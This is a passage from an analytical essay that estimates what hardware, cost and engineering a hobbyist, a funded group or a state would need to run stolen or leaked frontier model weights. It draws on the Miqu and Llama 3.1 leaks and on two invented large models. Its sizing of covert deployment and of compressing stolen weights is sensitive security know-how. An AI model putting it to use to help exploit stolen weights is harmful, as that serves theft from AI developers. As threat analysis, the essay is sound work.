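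Miqu was easy to run because Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2, whose design llama.cpp already supported, and because the leaked files were ready to use. Miqu shows that hardware is a small obstacle when a private model has a familiar design and a convenient format. It doesn't show how long people would have needed to run a model with an unfamiliar design from the weights alone.

Llama 3.1 405B leaked too late to test this. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reports that it allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan on 22 July 2024, one day before Meta released it. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* lists the download size as 763.84 GB. If that figure is in binary units, the download is about 820 GB, which would fit a model stored at 16 bits per weight.

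Those weights were too large for a server with eight 80 GB cards. Willison reported on the day of the release that Meta had provided an 8-bit version so that the model would fit on one server. Hobbyists compressed the model further, and *Custom quantizations of the base Meta-Llama-3.1-405B* includes a version for a Mac with 192 GB of memory, which leaves less than 4 bits for each weight. The model is dense, so if its weights filled 180 GB, an M2 Ultra could generate at most 4.4 tokens a second. Some early conversions went wrong even though Meta's documentation was available. *Meta Llama 3.1 405B Instruct GGUF FIXED* reports that the other versions in circulation used the wrong tokenizer.

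Security failures at AI companies in 2026 did not provide a better test. In April, a few members of a private Discord group used Anthropic's Mythos without permission, as Fortune (2026) reported, but only on the company's systems and without having the weights. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* adds that Anthropic exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code for about three hours, though not necessarily code for running a model. It also describes unreleased OpenAI models appearing briefly in a menu, without their weights. No theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been publicly confirmed, although a thief would have good reason to keep one secret, and the company might too.

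### How large a stolen model might be

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters in their leading models. The usual figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion, is an unconfirmed estimate. If it is right, GPT-4 would take up about 1 TB at 4.5 bits per weight. That is less than Kimi K3, which hobbyists have run from a laptop's disk.

Newer closed models could be larger or smaller than that. More parameters generally make a model better, but companies also want to keep running costs down, and small models have improved quickly. Since nobody outside the companies knows their sizes, the table uses two invented mixture-of-experts models, both at 4.5 bits per weight. One has 2 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, and the other has 10 trillion and uses 200 billion.

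| | 2 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1.1 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Weights read per token | 28 GB | 113 GB |
| 512 GB M5 Ultra Macs needed | 3 | 12 |
| Price of the Macs | $66,900 | $267,600 |
| Speed ceiling if the Macs work in turn, tokens/s | 43 | 11 |
| 80 GB data-centre cards needed | 16 | 80 |
| Rent for one day at $2 per card per hour | $768 | $3,840 |
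| Shortest time per token from a laptop's drive | 1.1 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

The last row assumes that half the parameters used for each token are the same every time and stay in memory, and that the drive reads 12.8 GB a second. Those parameters would take up 14 GB in the first case and 56 GB in the second. The working memory needed for long texts is unknown in both cases because it depends on the model's design.

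Other assumptions would change the results a great deal. If the 2-trillion-parameter model were dense, the Macs would have to read all 1.1 TB for each token and could generate only about one token a second. If the thief had 16-bit weights and was unwilling to compress them, they would take up 4 TB or 20 TB.

Compressing stolen weights would not take much hardware. GPTQ compressed a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU, and at that rate a 10-trillion-parameter model would take nine or ten days and cost under $500. But GPTQ runs sample text through the model, so the thief would first need to know how the model works.

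### A hobbyist, a funded group and a state

A lone hobbyist could afford to run either model slowly, provided someone else had already written the software. Kimi K3 took about 3 seconds per token on a 64 GB laptop, including at least 1.3 seconds to read the experts. If reading took the same share of the time for the invented models, a 10,000-token answer would take about 7 hours from the smaller one and 28 from the larger. Without working software, the hobbyist would have to rebuild the model's design alone, which even the most optimistic guess on LessWrong put at many months of work for one person. If the model leaked publicly, however, one skilled programmer could write the software for everybody, as happened with LLaMA.

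A funded group could buy three Macs or rent 80 data-centre cards for a few days. It could also hire several engineers, who would do in a few weeks what would take one person many months, if the design were mostly familiar. Finding engineers able and willing to do this in secret might be harder than paying for the machines, and a company renting out so many linked cards might ask what they were for.

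A state has its own engineers and data centres, so whether it has enough hardware depends on how many people or agents it wants the model to serve. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wanted 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. If each chip had 80 GB of memory, 16,000 could hold 200 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model.

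Serving the public would take much more of this supply. In February 2025 DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 cards to serve V3 and R1. The larger invented model needs 5.4 times as much arithmetic per token, so the same traffic would take nearly 10,000 comparable cards, more than half of what Liang could get.
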